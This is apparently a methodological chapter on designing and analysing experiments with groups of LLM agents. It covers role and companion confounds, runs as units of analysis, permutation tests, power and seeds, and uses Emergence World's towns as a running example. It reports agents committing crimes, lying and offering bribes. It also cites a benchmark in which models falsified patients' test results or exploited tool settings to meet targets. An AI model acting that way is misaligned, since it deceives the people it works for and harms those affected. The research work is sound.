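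In other tasks, group size seems to matter less. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tests GPT-5 mini and two open-weight models in groups of 20 to 500 agents that choose between opposing opinions. The agents followed the majority in much the same way at every size, and slightly more strongly in some of the larger groups. That is reassuring for research on large groups, but Llama's reversal in the naming game appeared at a group size of six, which is below the range tested here.

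Quadir reports that the naming-game team recommends testing a range of group sizes. In a shared fishery, the investigator must also decide whether to enlarge the lake along with the group. If the lake holds 100 tons, going from five agents to ten cuts the fair share from ten tons to five. A model that always requests ten tons would keep the lake healthy all year in a group of five but empty it in the first month in a group of ten. Keeping the lake the same size therefore tests whether agents adjust to having more neighbours. Doubling it keeps the fair share at ten tons and tests how group size affects the discussion. A report should state which version it used.

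### What companions do to a comparison

An all-Alder lake and an all-Birch lake can have the same size, rules and prompts, but their agents still differ in both model and neighbours. An Alder agent lives among Alders, and a Birch agent lives among Birches. In an invented example, an investigator places one agent of each model among Alder neighbours and another among Birch neighbours, then records how many tons each asks for in the second month, after seeing what its neighbours took in the first.

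| | Four Alder companions | Four Birch companions |
|---|---|---|
| Alder agent | 10 | 12 |
| Birch agent | 11 | 15 |

Agents take 10 tons each in the all-Alder lake and 15 in the all-Birch lake, a gap of five tons. A Birch asks for only one ton more than an Alder would among Alders, and three tons more among Birches. The rest of the gap comes from how agents respond to their neighbours, because both kinds take more when those around them do.

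A company replacing all its agents needs the five-ton figure, because its new agents will interact with each other, while a company adding one agent to a market full of Alders needs the one-ton figure. A headline based on two single-model lakes would lead the second company to expect far more overfishing than it would see.

### The mixed town

The case for "normative drift" in Emergence World rests on its mixed town. Akkil and colleagues break down 237 violations by agent.

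| Agent | Role | Model | Violations | Violations per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Resource strategist | Gemini | 114 | 7.8 |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Gemini | 102 | 3.1 |
| Anchor | Conflict mediator | Gemini | 3 | 0.6 |
| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Grok | 9 | 1.4 |
| Anvil | Capability architect | Grok | 1 | 0.2 |
| Genome | Scientist | Grok | 0 | 0 |
| Horizon | Explorer | GPT-5-mini | 4 | 2.0 |
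| Spark | Innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0.1 |
| Kade | Risk researcher | Claude | 3 | 0.07 |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Claude | 0 | 0 |

Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations, or 91 per cent. Both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the all-Gemini town also had the most crime. The model may not fully explain the violations, though, because Anchor also ran on Gemini and committed only three. Anchor took fewer actions, roughly 500 against about 3,300 for Mira, but it would still have committed about 15 violations at Mira's rate and nearly 40 at Flora's.

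The wording of the roles doesn't explain the pattern any better. Anchor is the agent whose instructions recommend physical confrontation, yet it was the most peaceful of the three Gemini agents. Flora's role mentions destabilising rivals, but only through resources, and Mira's is about social experiments. Perhaps Gemini responds strongly to some roles and weakly to others. Or Flora and Mira may have been in a single long feud, which would make their 216 violations closer to one event than to 216 separate signs of Gemini's character.

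Grok's violation rate changed most, falling from 4.6 per cent of actions in the Grok agents' own town to 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Gemini's rate fell slightly, from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent, while GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent and Claude's from zero to 0.04 per cent. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents, and that living with less law-abiding agents made the Claude agents' behaviour slightly worse.

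The two explanations are hard to reconcile. The researchers write that a "low-violation majority" surrounded the Grok agents, but elsewhere that the Claude agents lived among a "high-violation majority". Both descriptions are defensible, because most residents rarely broke the rules while two of them did so constantly. But if the same group can count as a good influence on one model and a bad influence on another, its influence could explain almost any result. The evidence for corruption is also thin. It consists of three violations in 8,168 actions, all by Kade, whose role is to take risks that others avoid.

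Grok's tenfold drop is too large to dismiss, and calmer neighbours may well have contributed. It has several other possible causes, though:

- **Roles.** The 4.6 per cent is an average over all ten roles, while the 0.4 per cent covers only three. Blackbox, the one Grok agent with instructions to take what it can, committed nine of the ten Grok violations.
- **Time.** The Grok town lasted only a few days, which were violent from the first evening. The mixed town ran for 15 days, long enough for quieter periods to lower the average.
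- **Settings.** The list of models for the mixed town gives "grok-4-1-fast" without the label that marks the non-reasoning version. This is probably just an abbreviation, but if reasoning was on, the Grok agents in the two towns weren't running in the same way.

Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, because Kade broke the rules in 0.07 per cent of its actions when it ran on Claude and in 3.6 per cent when it ran on Grok. But the Claude figure comes from the mixed town and the Grok figure from the all-Grok town, so Kade's companions changed along with its model. By the researchers' own argument, the companions could account for some of the difference.

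Lying followed yet another pattern. Of the 12 lies that the researchers confirmed in the mixed town, Gemini agents told ten and Claude agents none. In the single-model towns, they confirmed 18 lies about credits among the Claude agents and only five lies of any kind among the Gemini agents. This reversal is hard to explain if lying is a trait of the model, though the researchers take the mixed-town result as more evidence that conduct depends on the model. The mixed town had only two Claude agents, one of them cast as the community's conscience, so the change could come from the agents' roles, the other agents around them or chance.

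Each role appears once in the mixed town, always with the same model. A theory that gave every role its own rate of violence would fit all ten agents perfectly and leave no differences for the model to explain. A theory based on models alone would fit less well, since it would attribute the differences among Flora, Mira and Anchor to chance. Both theories are too simple, and the data from these ten agents can't show how to combine them. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town, most of the crime came from one role profile, so the roles can't be ignored.

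The existing logs allow a better comparison. Blackbox, Anvil and Genome each ran on Grok in both the all-Grok town and the mixed town. Comparing each agent with itself over the same number of days would hold the model and role constant and change only the agents around it. The comparison would still rest on one run of each town, but it would remove two of the rival explanations for Grok's drop.

### Rotating the roles and the company

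A new study could be designed to separate the three influences. It could use the same make-up as the mixed town, with two Claude agents, two GPT agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. The researchers would arrange the ten roles in a circle, assign the models to them, and move every model one place round the circle for each new run. After ten runs, Claude and GPT would each have played every role twice, and Grok and Gemini three times. Flora's role would then have the same influence on each model's average, so it could no longer make one model look worse than another.

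Moving the models in a fixed order keeps the same models next to each other on the circle, so if Flora and Mira have neighbouring roles, they will often share a model, as they did in the original town. Shuffling the order between sets of ten runs solves this. Investigators should also rotate models through the roles in simpler games whenever the roles differ, for example by having each model play both buyer and seller, or take a turn as the king in Borah's common fund.

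Rotation balances the roles but does not change the mix of models in the town. To measure how the other agents affect an agent's behaviour, the investigator also has to vary how many agents run on each model. In the fishery, this could mean running lakes with zero to five Alders, several times each. Plotting an Alder agent's catch against the number of Birches around it would show whether one Birch is enough to change its behaviour or whether it takes a majority.

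Adding models quickly increases the number of combinations. With four models, there are 16 ways to choose one model for the single agent and one for its nine companions. Rotating the single agent through all ten roles makes 160 towns before any repeats. That is practical for a game that lasts minutes but very expensive for one that lasts 15 days. Shorter runs would help. Akkil and colleagues report that their towns had diverged within the first week, so a week may be long enough for many questions. An investigator could also limit the test to two models and the few roles that matter most to the claim.

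Two-player games make it much easier to vary each model's partners. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post, describes a tournament in which each of more than 100 models plays every other. The roughly 10,000 games come to about two per pair, too few to show how one particular model treats another. But each model's average covers about a hundred partners, so no single partner can distort it much. Both players also have the same role, so there is no need to rotate roles.

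Some buyers don't need to separate these influences. A company that will always use Gemini for one job and Claude for another, in fixed numbers and with fixed prompts, can test that exact arrangement repeatedly to find out whether it is safe to run. The company would have to test again after replacing any of the models or changing their jobs, because it wouldn't know which part of the arrangement had produced the result.

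## How many runs are needed and what counts as one observation

Rotating the roles and varying the neighbours removes several rival explanations for a difference between models, but only repeated runs can rule out luck. It is easy to overestimate how much repetition a study contains. A town of ten agents produces thousands of logged actions in 15 days, but the whole run counts as one observation when comparing models.

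### One town, one observation

When Blackbox and Anchor punched each other in the Grok town, the log recorded two crimes, but the second probably wouldn't have happened without the first. Agents also read one another's messages, vote on one another's proposals and remember who stole from them, so one early quarrel can raise the crime count for days. The quarrel might never happen if the investigator started the town again, so the only way to learn how often it happens is to start the town many times.

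The *unit of analysis* is the level at which a study draws its conclusion. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes it from the unit of observation, which is a single reply from a model, and from the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing an investigator samples or manipulates independently. In a single-model town, the investigator chooses one model for all the agents, and the agents then influence each other, so the experimental unit is the run. Treating a run's agents or actions as independent observations is *pseudoreplication*, which leaves the averages unchanged but makes them look far more certain than they are.

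What counts as one observation depends on the claim. For a claim about a model family, each model is one observation, so a nested design needs several models per family. For a claim about a single reaction, an observation can be smaller than a run. Rehm's 2,400 votes on the expulsion law came from separate calls to the models, so they are good evidence of how those models vote on that law. They are not evidence of how often agents write such laws, because the law came from a single run.

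Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, simulated 12,278 people leaving a graduation ceremony in a stadium, using a language model to decide where each person went. They ran each version 16 times with different walking speeds and delays, and their sample size is 16.

Separate runs can share parts of their setup too. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) tested all 36 combinations of three models, four topics and three *seeds* (numbers that fix a program's random choices). Combinations with the same seed had the same starting opinions and networks of contacts. The paper therefore treats its tests as a check of consistency within those 36 cases and doesn't claim that the results generalise beyond them.

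### Identical copies after thirty rounds of talk

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested what conversation does to agents that start out identical. In each run, eight copies of a Qwen model formed a committee that had to divide a budget, in a scenario about either community grants or a company's move to automation. Four copies received one briefing and four received another with different priorities. The copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, only with others given the same briefing. Each copy took an unrelated ten-question personality test before and after the conversations. The researchers added up how far each copy's scores had moved on five traits, then averaged these totals over the eight copies to get one number per run.

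In other runs, the copies had the same briefings but never talked. Their scores still moved by about 0.7 points because the model's answers vary by chance. When the copies talked, their scores moved an extra 0.917 points in the first scenario (p = 0.0008) and 0.912 in the second (p = 0.0039), where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if conversation had no effect. The extra shift is small, under a fifth of a point per trait on a five-point scale, but consistent. In the first scenario, scores moved further in all eight runs with conversation than in any of the five without.

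Talking to others may not be the main cause. In a third set of runs, each copy had its briefing and made as many calls to the model as before, but used them to reason alone. This raised the drift by 0.688 and 0.713 points, about three quarters of the effect of conversation. The remaining gap between talking and reasoning alone, 0.230 and 0.200 points, could be chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). A long history changes a model's later answers, but the experiment doesn't show how much the model's conversation partners contribute.

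Agents are dependent when those in the same run change together. Drift alone doesn't make them dependent either, because eight agents could all change without influencing each other. Their writing provides some direct evidence of dependence. Over the rounds, copies that talked to each other used increasingly similar words compared with copies in the other group, while copies that worked alone did not. But copies from the same run showed little resemblance in how far their personality test results moved.

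Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population counts as one replicate. Their recommendation is sound because agents that read each other's messages can affect each other's results, and nobody knows in advance how strongly. However, the drift they measured is weaker support for it than the paper's title suggests.

Their data also show that counting agents instead of runs can greatly lower the p-value. In one check, they switched off the module that organised the agents' memories, then compared three runs that had briefings and conversation with three that had neither. For the first scenario, counting 24 agents on each side gives p = 0.00000006, while counting three runs on each side gives p = 0.10, which most journals would not accept as a finding.

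The effect of conversation also varied by model. With eight runs against five in each scenario, the effect was 1.6 and 1.3 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but only 0.11 and 0.003 for GPT-4.1-mini. Researchers comparing model families therefore can't assume that agents are equally independent in every condition.

### What ten agents are worth

A formula converts dependence into a loss of sample size. The *intraclass correlation*, *r*, is the share of the total variation between agents that comes from differences between runs. If agents from the same run are no more alike than agents from different runs, *r* is 0. If they are identical within each run, it is 1. With *m* agents per run, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent agents by the *design effect*:

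design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

For ten agents and *r* = 0.5, this is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the ten agents are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents. Adding more agents to the town barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. At *r* = 0.5, a town of a thousand agents is equivalent to just under two independent ones.

The *r* of 0.5 is only an illustration. Zheng and colleagues estimated values between −0.079 and 0.129 for their personality test, and the highest came from a condition without conversation. At 0.129, the eight copies in each run have a design effect of 1.9, so 40 copies in five runs provide as much information as 21 independent copies. *r* is much higher for outcomes that agents share directly. A fishery collapse affects all five fishers at once, so *r* is 1 and the five count as one observation.

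Even a very small correlation between actions matters when each action is counted as an observation. The two Claude agents in the mixed town took 8,168 actions in total. If *r* = 0.01, the design effect is about 83, so those actions provide about as much information as 99 independent ones.

The formula can't correct the sample size of a study with one run per condition, because estimating *r* requires comparing runs. With several runs, the simplest solution is to reduce each run to one number, such as its crime count, and compare those numbers.

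### What a few runs can prove

Suppose Alder's three lakes all last longer than Birch's three. If the model made no difference, every way of dividing the six results into two groups of three would be equally likely. Two of the 20 possible divisions separate the results completely, one with Alder ahead and one with Birch ahead, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is an *exact permutation test*, and with three runs per model its p-value can never be lower than 0.10.

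| Runs per model | Ways to divide the results | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0022 |

With one run per model, a permutation test gives p = 1.0 whether the two towns had 0 and 683 crimes or 0 and 1. Akkil and colleagues reported one run per world, so the test cannot detect a difference between their models. Three runs are common in this field. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), for example, reports three runs of each condition, with groups of three models talking for 200 rounds. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a permutation test needs at least four runs per model, and with four it detects a difference only if every run of one model scores higher than every run of the other.

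A t-test can give a much lower p-value from three runs because it assumes that results follow a bell curve. Three runs can't confirm that assumption, and it is doubtful for a town that may either stay peaceful or slide into a feud.

The same reasoning applies to survival rates. The 60-point gap between the two Claude models in Rehm's ordinary lake comes from five runs of each model, with no successes for one and three for the other. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur 17 per cent of the time, so the gap may be luck.

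Comparing several models makes false alarms more likely. Four models form six pairs, and if each comparison had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and all six were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. The true figure is somewhat lower because the pairs share models. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/6 = 0.0083. Getting a p-value below that takes at least five runs per model, and five is only just enough. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* uses Holm's method, which applies the strictest threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. It still requires five runs here, because the smallest p-value has to fall below 0.0083 first.

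Every extra measure adds comparisons as well. A study that compares four models on crimes, survivors, votes, laws and lies makes 30 comparisons and needs p-values below 0.0017, which takes seven runs per model. Naming one main measure before the first run avoids most of these comparisons.

An investigator can first test whether the choice of model matters at all, which takes fewer runs than finding out which models differ. Two runs of each of four models give eight results, which can be sorted into four pairs in 105 ways. If the real pairing groups similar results better than the other 104, p is 1/105, or about 0.0095. Eight runs could show that the model matters, but they couldn't support a ranking.

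Investigators can also match runs. Hansen and colleagues used the same five seeds in every version of the Energy Society, so each version had the same sequences of exam questions. Matching removes differences caused by an easy or hard set of questions, but an exact test on matched pairs can only swap the labels within each pair. Five pairs allow 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

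### What a clean record shows

The Claude town had no crime, which invites the conclusion that Claude towns don't have crime. Suppose each Claude town has a probability *q* of seeing at least one crime. The chance that *n* towns in a row have none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The highest *q* that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would occur 5 per cent of the time:

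(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After one clean run, this upper bound is 95 per cent, so the result is still consistent with a model whose towns have crime 19 times out of 20. The bound falls to 45 per cent after five clean runs and 9.5 per cent after thirty. For larger numbers of clean runs, it is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs. Getting the bound below 1 per cent takes 299 clean runs.

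Counting actions instead of runs can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If the Claude agents had taken 10,000 actions, the same formula would put the chance of a crime at no more than 0.03 per cent per action. The formula assumes that the actions are independent, but they would not be if the town stayed peaceful because of a rule that the agents happened to adopt on the first day.

By the same calculation, and at the same level of confidence, one extinct Grok town shows that Grok towns die out at least 5 per cent of the time. The two single runs are therefore compatible with Grok and Claude towns being equally likely to die out.

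### Choosing the number of runs

For most comparisons the number of runs depends on how large the difference is compared with the variation between runs. Let *d* be the difference between two models' averages divided by the standard deviation between runs of the same model. At a threshold of 0.05, an investigator who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (a *power* of 80 per cent) needs about

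16 / *d*² runs per model.

The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, where 1.96 corresponds to the threshold and 0.84 to the power.

| Difference, *d* | How often a run of the higher-scoring model beats a run of the other | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 64 |
| 1 | 76% | 16 |
| 2 | 92% | 4 |

The rule underestimates how many runs are needed when that number is small. At *d* = 2, a t-test needs six runs per model, not the four the rule gives. With four runs per model, a permutation test can reach significance only if every run of one model scores higher than every run of the other, which happens only about half the time at this effect size.

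Yes-or-no outcomes require many runs because each run gives little information. Telling a 75 per cent survival rate from a 45 per cent one takes about 39 runs per model. In GovSim, GPT-4o survived in eight of 15 runs and Claude 3 Opus in seven. Confirming a lead that narrow would take around 900 runs per model. Recording how many months a lake lasted, or how much each group caught, usually gives more information per run.

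The number of runs varies widely across published studies. Hansen and colleagues used five seeds per version, which by the rule of 16 is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. Five seeds can therefore detect large effects, such as agents starting to revive each other when the prompt gives them a shared goal.

Zhao and colleagues based their figure of 16 runs on a pilot study. They divided the significance threshold by three because they had three measures, and planned for the weakest effect they had seen, 0.9 standard deviations. Sixteen was enough because their runs were matched. A matched comparison needs only about half as many runs per version as an unmatched one, provided the effect size *d* is measured relative to the spread of the differences within pairs. Because they ran each setting only once, they acknowledge that they can't separate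 the language model's randomness from the effect of the settings.

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, ran a 30-day simulation of a technology forum 30 times. They note that nearly all studies of this kind report a single run, which they liken to drawing conclusions from one case study. A comparison of two models with 30 runs each would detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also used 30 runs, for tests of reasoning. Its power analysis found that nine runs would be enough to show that scores varied too much between runs, and the rest were for more demanding analyses.

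*When is Enough Enough?* (Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman, 2026) proposes using the simulation's results to decide the number of runs. Researchers start with at least 30 and add one at a time until the variance divided by the mean stops changing by more than a preset threshold. This shows when there are enough runs to estimate the spread, but not whether there are enough to estimate the difference between two models. The method also fails when the mean is zero, as it is for the number of crimes in a town without crime.

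The work of Lofgren and colleagues is most useful as a warning about simulations that are easy to repeat, because with enough runs any difference becomes statistically significant. If one model survives 50 per cent of the time and another 52 per cent, 10,000 runs of each will usually give a p-value below 0.05, although few buyers would care about two percentage points. A study with thousands of short games should therefore report the size of the difference and its uncertainty, and say in advance how large a difference would matter.

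### Why a seed doesn't repeat a run

A seed alone doesn't make a run repeatable, though researchers sometimes report one as if it did. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software then picks a token using random numbers. The seed fixes only the random numbers, and a commercial service doesn't guarantee that the probabilities stay the same.

Rounding is one reason the same request can get slightly different probabilities each time. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a service processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The probabilities can therefore depend on how busy the service is. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this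 hardly affects tokens whose probability is near 0 or 1, but matters for those between about 0.2 and 0.8, where the model could plausibly produce a different token.

Providers may also replace a model with a new version under the same name, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). OpenAI warns that identical requests may give different answers over time and supplies a "fingerprint" that helps users notice when its system has changed.

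Small differences between runs can grow quickly when a model acts as an agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, in twelve configurations. Half of the configurations used a temperature of zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token and should remove chance. Runs still diverged, typically within the first 1 per cent of their text. In one pair, the agents wrote the same 93 tokens, then one decided to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. They looked in different places, and only one of them fixed the fault. A town has ten agents reading each other's text, so its runs can diverge at many more points.

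*Belief-State Engine* (2026) suggests running the conditions of a comparison on the same day, using a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one, and repeating the experiment on a model whose weights anyone can download. Running the conditions side by side also prevents an unannounced update from affecting only one of them. Seeds remain useful for everything outside the model, such as the order in which agents act.

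Exact repeats of a run let others check a result, but they don't add evidence about how a model tends to behave. In one part of their experiment, Zheng and colleagues did three runs at a temperature of zero, without briefings or conversation, and all three gave identical answers. A hundred more would have given the same answers. Estimating a model's tendencies requires runs that are free to differ.

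### When runs are expensive

The obvious objection to 16 runs per model is cost. Four models would need 64 towns of 15 days each, or 960 town-days of calls to commercial models. Running the towns at the same time doesn't reduce that cost. There are several ways to get more evidence from a limited budget.

The simplest way to get more runs is to make each one shorter. For roughly the price of one 15-day Claude town, an investigator could run 15 towns for a day each. If none had any crime, the upper bound on the chance of first-day crime would be 18 per cent, compared with 95 per cent after a single crime-free town. Since fighting in the Grok town began on the first evening, one-day runs could test much of what the headlines claimed. They couldn't show slow changes, such as the steady rise of crime in the Gemini town. A sensible plan might use many short runs to compare models and a few long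 ones to look for behaviour that emerges later.

Pilot runs give a rough first estimate of the spread, which is used in the rule of 16. With five pilot runs and results that follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. The required number of runs is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it could be anywhere from a third to eight times the number first calculated. Investigators should plan with a cautiously high figure for the spread, and with the smallest difference that would matter to them instead of the difference seen in the pilot, which may be due to chance.

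**Sequential stopping** means checking the results as they arrive and ending early when the answer is clear. Ordinary tests are unsuitable for this because five checks at the 0.05 threshold, after equal batches of runs, raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14 per cent. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a method that keeps the overall rate of false alarms under control. After each result, the investigator calculates the probability that the planned test would reach significance at its full size if the models were equal from that point on, and stops when this probability is high enough.

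The method in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) ends testing once the estimate is precise enough. In nine trials with question-and-answer tests and writing tasks, this cut between 57 and 97 per cent of about 2,000 planned attempts and barely changed the scores. A comparison planned with 16 towns has much less to cut. The method is also slower to stop when a model almost never does something, because stopping early could miss a rare but important event. Early stopping saves least when models are similar, since they may need almost the whole test (*Are We Testing Too Much?*, 2026). *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) points out that some methods assume independent samples, so an investigator should apply them to whole runs and not to the days within one town.

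Researchers testing a claim that something never happens can stop at the first counterexample without any special method for early stopping. For example, a single crime refutes the claim that Claude towns never have crime.

**Hierarchical models** are statistical models that represent the nested structure of data, such as actions within agents, agents within runs and runs within AI models. They estimate all the levels together, so the estimate for a group with little data also uses data from the other groups. Four runs of one AI model give a poor estimate of the spread between runs, but four runs of each of four models give a considerably better one if the spread is similar in all of them. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, developed software for this at the UK AI Security Institute, partly because testing advanced systems is expensive. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters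 for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignored this structure could produce false differences between AI models, and that hierarchical models gave the most stable results for agents. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report, use related statistical models to show how much of the variation comes from each source.

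Borrowing would be risky for Emergence World because it assumes a similar spread between runs for every AI model. Crime does not vary between runs if a model's towns are always peaceful, but it may vary a great deal if the model is prone to feuds. With only one run per AI model, there is no data on the spread between runs, so a hierarchical model's answer will depend on what the analyst assumed about it.

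### When a few runs are enough

One run is enough to show that something can happen, such as agents voting to delete a colleague, and that may be all a safety tester needs to know.

A few runs can also support a comparison if the outcomes are far apart and the investigator already knows that the spread is small. In the coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, repeated runs of the same agent had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, so one or two runs per agent would usually reveal a 10-point gap. But they knew the spread only because they had run every agent ten times. Each run also averaged results over 500 separate tasks, which removed much of the random variation. A run of a town produces only one history, so it lacks that averaging.

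By the rule of 16, one run per model is enough when the difference is at least four standard deviations. The Gemini town had 683 crimes and the Claude town had none, so one run of each would be enough if the standard deviation between runs were known to be about 170 or less. The published results don't report this standard deviation, and there is some reason to expect it to be large. In the mixed town, Flora and Mira alone committed 216 violations. If two agents can add that many, a single feud could change a run's total by hundreds.

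## Measuring the behaviour: counts, rates and automated judges

Investigators have to decide what to count, however many times they run a town. The Gemini town had 683 crimes in 15 days, and the Grok town had 183 in about four days, by which time all its agents were dead. The Gemini total is nearly four times as large, but both towns had about 46 crimes a day. Crimes made up 5.3 per cent of all the agents' actions in the Gemini town and 4.6 per cent in the Grok town. Euronews (2026) reported that the researchers had measured the "crime rate", but gave only the totals.

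### Exposure and survivorship

*Exposure* is the time during which an agent could have done whatever the investigator is counting. A convenient unit is the agent-day, or one agent alive for one day. All ten Gemini agents survived, so they had 150 agent-days and a rate of about 4.6 crimes per agent-day. The ten Grok agents had at most 40 agent-days over four days, which would give the same rate, but some died early and had less time. If they died at a steady pace, the Grok town had only about 20 agent-days and a rate of about nine crimes per agent-day, twice Gemini's.

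The paper gives the number of agents alive at the end but not when each one died, so this rate is a guess. The Grok town's duration is also uncertain. If it lasted closer to six days, as the dates in the appendix suggest, the daily figure falls from 46 to 31.

An average can also hide a trend. The Gemini town grew more violent over time, so its average includes violent later days that the Grok agents never reached. Comparing the same days in both towns avoids this problem. Akkil and colleagues publish daily figures for every town, though these come from an AI classifier that also flags failed attempts and agents' mentions of past crimes. On the first five dates, it flagged 399 actions in the Grok town and 167 in the Gemini town. The classifier overcounted more in the Grok town, but scaling each town's flags to match its final crime total still gives about 176 crimes for Grok and 112 for Gemini.

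| Measure | Gemini town | Grok town |
|---|---|---|
| Total crimes | 683 | 183 |
| Crimes per day, if the Grok town lasted four days | 46 | 46 |
| Crimes per 100 actions | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Actions flagged in the first five dates | 167 | 399 |

Gemini is far ahead on the first measure, the two are about level on the next two, and Grok is far ahead on the last. The right measure depends on the claim. A company that plans to leave agents unattended for two weeks should care about the total and the rise towards the end. The claim that Grok agents turn violent faster should be tested on data from the early days.

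Deaths also change who is left to measure, and this *survivorship bias* affects more than crime figures. Akkil and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one agent has everything. They got 0.48 for the Claude town, 0.51 for the Gemini town and 0.59 for the mixed one. The two extinct towns have no score, and the mixed town's score covers only its three survivors. Some of the seven dead agents may have died because they were poor. Reporting how many agents were alive each day alongside that day's events would let readers correct for deaths themselves.

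### Restraint or inactivity

GPT-5-mini's ten agents committed two crimes and starved to death within a week. A low crime count could reflect *disposition*, meaning what a model tends to do when it has the chance and the ability, or a lack of *competence*, since agents that do very little also commit few crimes. These agents published 12 public posts, compared with 249 in the Claude town. They declared one of 90 possible relationships, and fewer than a quarter of the town's buildings were visited by at least three of them. Because they did so little and failed to keep themselves alive, their low crime count is weak evidence of whether they were disposed to commit crimes.

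Dividing crimes by actions helps only partly. GPT-5-mini's rate was 0.4 per cent, well below Grok's or Gemini's, but it is based on two crimes, and a third would have raised it by half. Rates per action also make talkative agents look better. In the mixed town, Flora and Mira committed similar numbers of violations, but Flora's rate was two and a half times Mira's because Mira took far more actions overall.

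Competence can also have the opposite effect, by making misconduct possible. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models office-like tasks with a target that they could miss honestly or reach by cheating. In one task, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial when only 30 qualified, and it could rewrite the others' test results. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b misbehaved in 29 per cent of runs and the larger gpt-oss-120b in 36 per cent. The larger model often read the source code of its tools and found settings to exploit. The smaller one ran the tools as supplied and accepted the result, so some of its better record came from not inspecting the tools. The larger of two Qwen models was the safer one, so size doesn't always have this effect.

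On the same benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick's rank depends on the measure. It had the second-lowest rate of intentional misconduct, at 16 per cent, but the third-highest average severity. Because it had so few serious violations, it must have received many scores of 1 or 2, the scores for negligence, unfinished work or an unethical plan that the agent considered and dropped.

An investigator can test whether the agents are able to steal by telling them to do so in separate runs. If they fail, the absence of theft in the main experiment is weak evidence of honesty.

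### Opportunities, attempts and completed acts

A count of completed crimes combines three quantities:

completed acts = opportunities × share of opportunities attempted × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an investigator records thefts in an Alder town and a Birch town and counts an opportunity to steal whenever an agent stands next to someone who has credits.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
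| Opportunities | 400 | 40 |
| Attempts | 20 | 20 |
| Completed thefts | 18 | 6 |

Alder agents completed three times as many thefts as Birch agents, but they tried to steal on only 5 per cent of their opportunities, while Birch agents tried on half of theirs. Birch agents are more inclined to steal but worse at it. Completed thefts matter to the victims, but attempts are more useful for predicting what a more capable Birch model would do.

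Agents partly create their own opportunities. An agent that stays at home to avoid trouble has few chances to steal, and dividing its thefts by its opportunities would not count that avoidance in its favour. This is a reason to publish all three numbers instead of a single ratio.

Akkil and colleagues count only crimes that succeeded, so their totals leave out failed robberies. Their data on corruption show how much this can matter. Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but across all five towns the researchers could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes. The Grok town looks corrupt if attempts are counted, but hardly any town does if only completed acts are. The definition of a bribe also guarantees that the Claude town has no completed bribes. A bribe means paying someone to harm a third party, and it counts as complete only if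 the harm follows, which couldn't happen in a town without crime.

### Two totals for the mixed town

The paper defines a crime, although Gizmodo wrote that the experiment didn't seem to. The definition doesn't explain why the blog post by Akkil and colleagues reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent gives 237.

The definition makes the gap slightly harder to explain. One of Kade's three violations in the breakdown was a threat against Flora, and threats aren't crimes under the definition. If the breakdown includes acts that the total leaves out, it should be larger than the total. The paper also gives conflicting counts of Flora's fires, 28 in the breakdown and 56 in a narrative appendix. Using the higher figure would close about a quarter of the gap. Counting the successful punches, thefts and fires in the released logs should resolve the rest.

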